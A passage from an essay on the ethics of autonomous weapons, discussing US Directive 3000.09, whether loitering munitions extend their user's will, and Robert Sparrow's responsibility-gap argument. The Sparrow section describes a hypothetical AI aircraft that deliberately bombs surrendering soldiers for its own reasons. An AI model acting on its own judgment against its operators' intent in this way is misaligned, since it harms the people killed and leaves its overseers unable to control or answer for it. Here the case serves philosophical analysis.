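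Under Directive 3000.09 the munition is autonomous, because the officer named a type of radar rather than selecting a particular one. If she had identified the four radars as a single battery, and the munition could attack nothing else, it would be semi-autonomous. She still couldn't predict which of the four it would hit, but she would have checked all four herself, so the munition would be far less likely to hit the weather radar by mistake. The American test is useful here because selecting a target usually means someone has looked at it.

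### Extending the user's will

Defenders of weapons like this one argue that users keep control of them by setting limits in advance. The officer has decided what kind of thing to attack, where, and until when, so the munition carries out her decision whichever radar it hits. It extends her will, as a rifle does. But a will-offloading system makes the decision for her. If she told a munition to attack "whatever threatens the convoy", it would have to determine what counted as a threat.

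This argument is convincing for the desert once she has moved the square away from the clinic, because she would willingly order a strike on each radar that remains. It is much less convincing for the port, where the limits permit a strike on a merchant ship whose radar matches the profile, though she never decided to attack merchant ships. Her limits are a specified goal, and like the courier firm's instruction to minimise late deliveries, they can leave out something she took for granted. So a munition extends her will only if she can foresee the kinds of strike her limits allow and would accept each of them. If she can't foresee them, she has left part of the decision to the munition, however precise the limits look.

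She may also change her mind after the launch. If a radar's crew surrenders half an hour later, she would want to spare them, but the munition will carry out her earlier decision. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while a weapon is in use, and that the user must understand the weapon and its surroundings. A shell also carries out an earlier decision, though usually one made only a minute or so before. A shorter time limit on the munition would bring its delay closer to the shell's, and a radio link that lets her call off the attack would help more, as long as the enemy doesn't jam it.

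### Sparrow's objection

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be wrong to send autonomous weapons to war at all. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. It does this for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too costly. His argument resembles Matthias's about the responsibility gap:

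1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. The programmers are not responsible for the bombing, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The officer who sent the aircraft is not responsible, because her orders did not determine its choice of target.
4. The aircraft is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
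5. It is therefore wrong to use such a machine.

Sparrow considers the argument that an officer who sends an autonomous aircraft accepts a risk, as she would in ordering an artillery barrage that might go astray. He answers that this treats the aircraft as an ordinary weapon, and that the more it really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.

Sparrow's argument applies better to a weapon that weighs up a whole situation and decides what deserves attacking than to the loitering munition. Unlike the machine he describes, the munition has no reasons of its own and can't decide that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If it hits a merchant ship in the port, the officer is responsible because she chose to send it there. If it makes an error in the desert that no test could have revealed, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same is true when a well-made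 shell goes astray because of a hidden flaw. Sparrow would have to show either that such accidents also make a war unjust, which would count against many ordinary weapons, or that the munition's error is a choice, as the aircraft's was.

His third step is doubtful even for the aircraft. An officer who knows that a machine may attack anyone, for reasons she can't foresee, is responsible for launching it. Sparrow could reply that she is guilty of recklessness but not of the massacre. The experts' draft of December 2025 simply declares that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. He could reply that a treaty can decide who is held responsible for a death without making it fair to blame them.

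But a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects doesn't depend on settling that dispute. The officer couldn't anticipate or limit what Sparrow's aircraft would do, so under the draft she would break the rule by using it in an attack, whether or not it bombed the prisoners.
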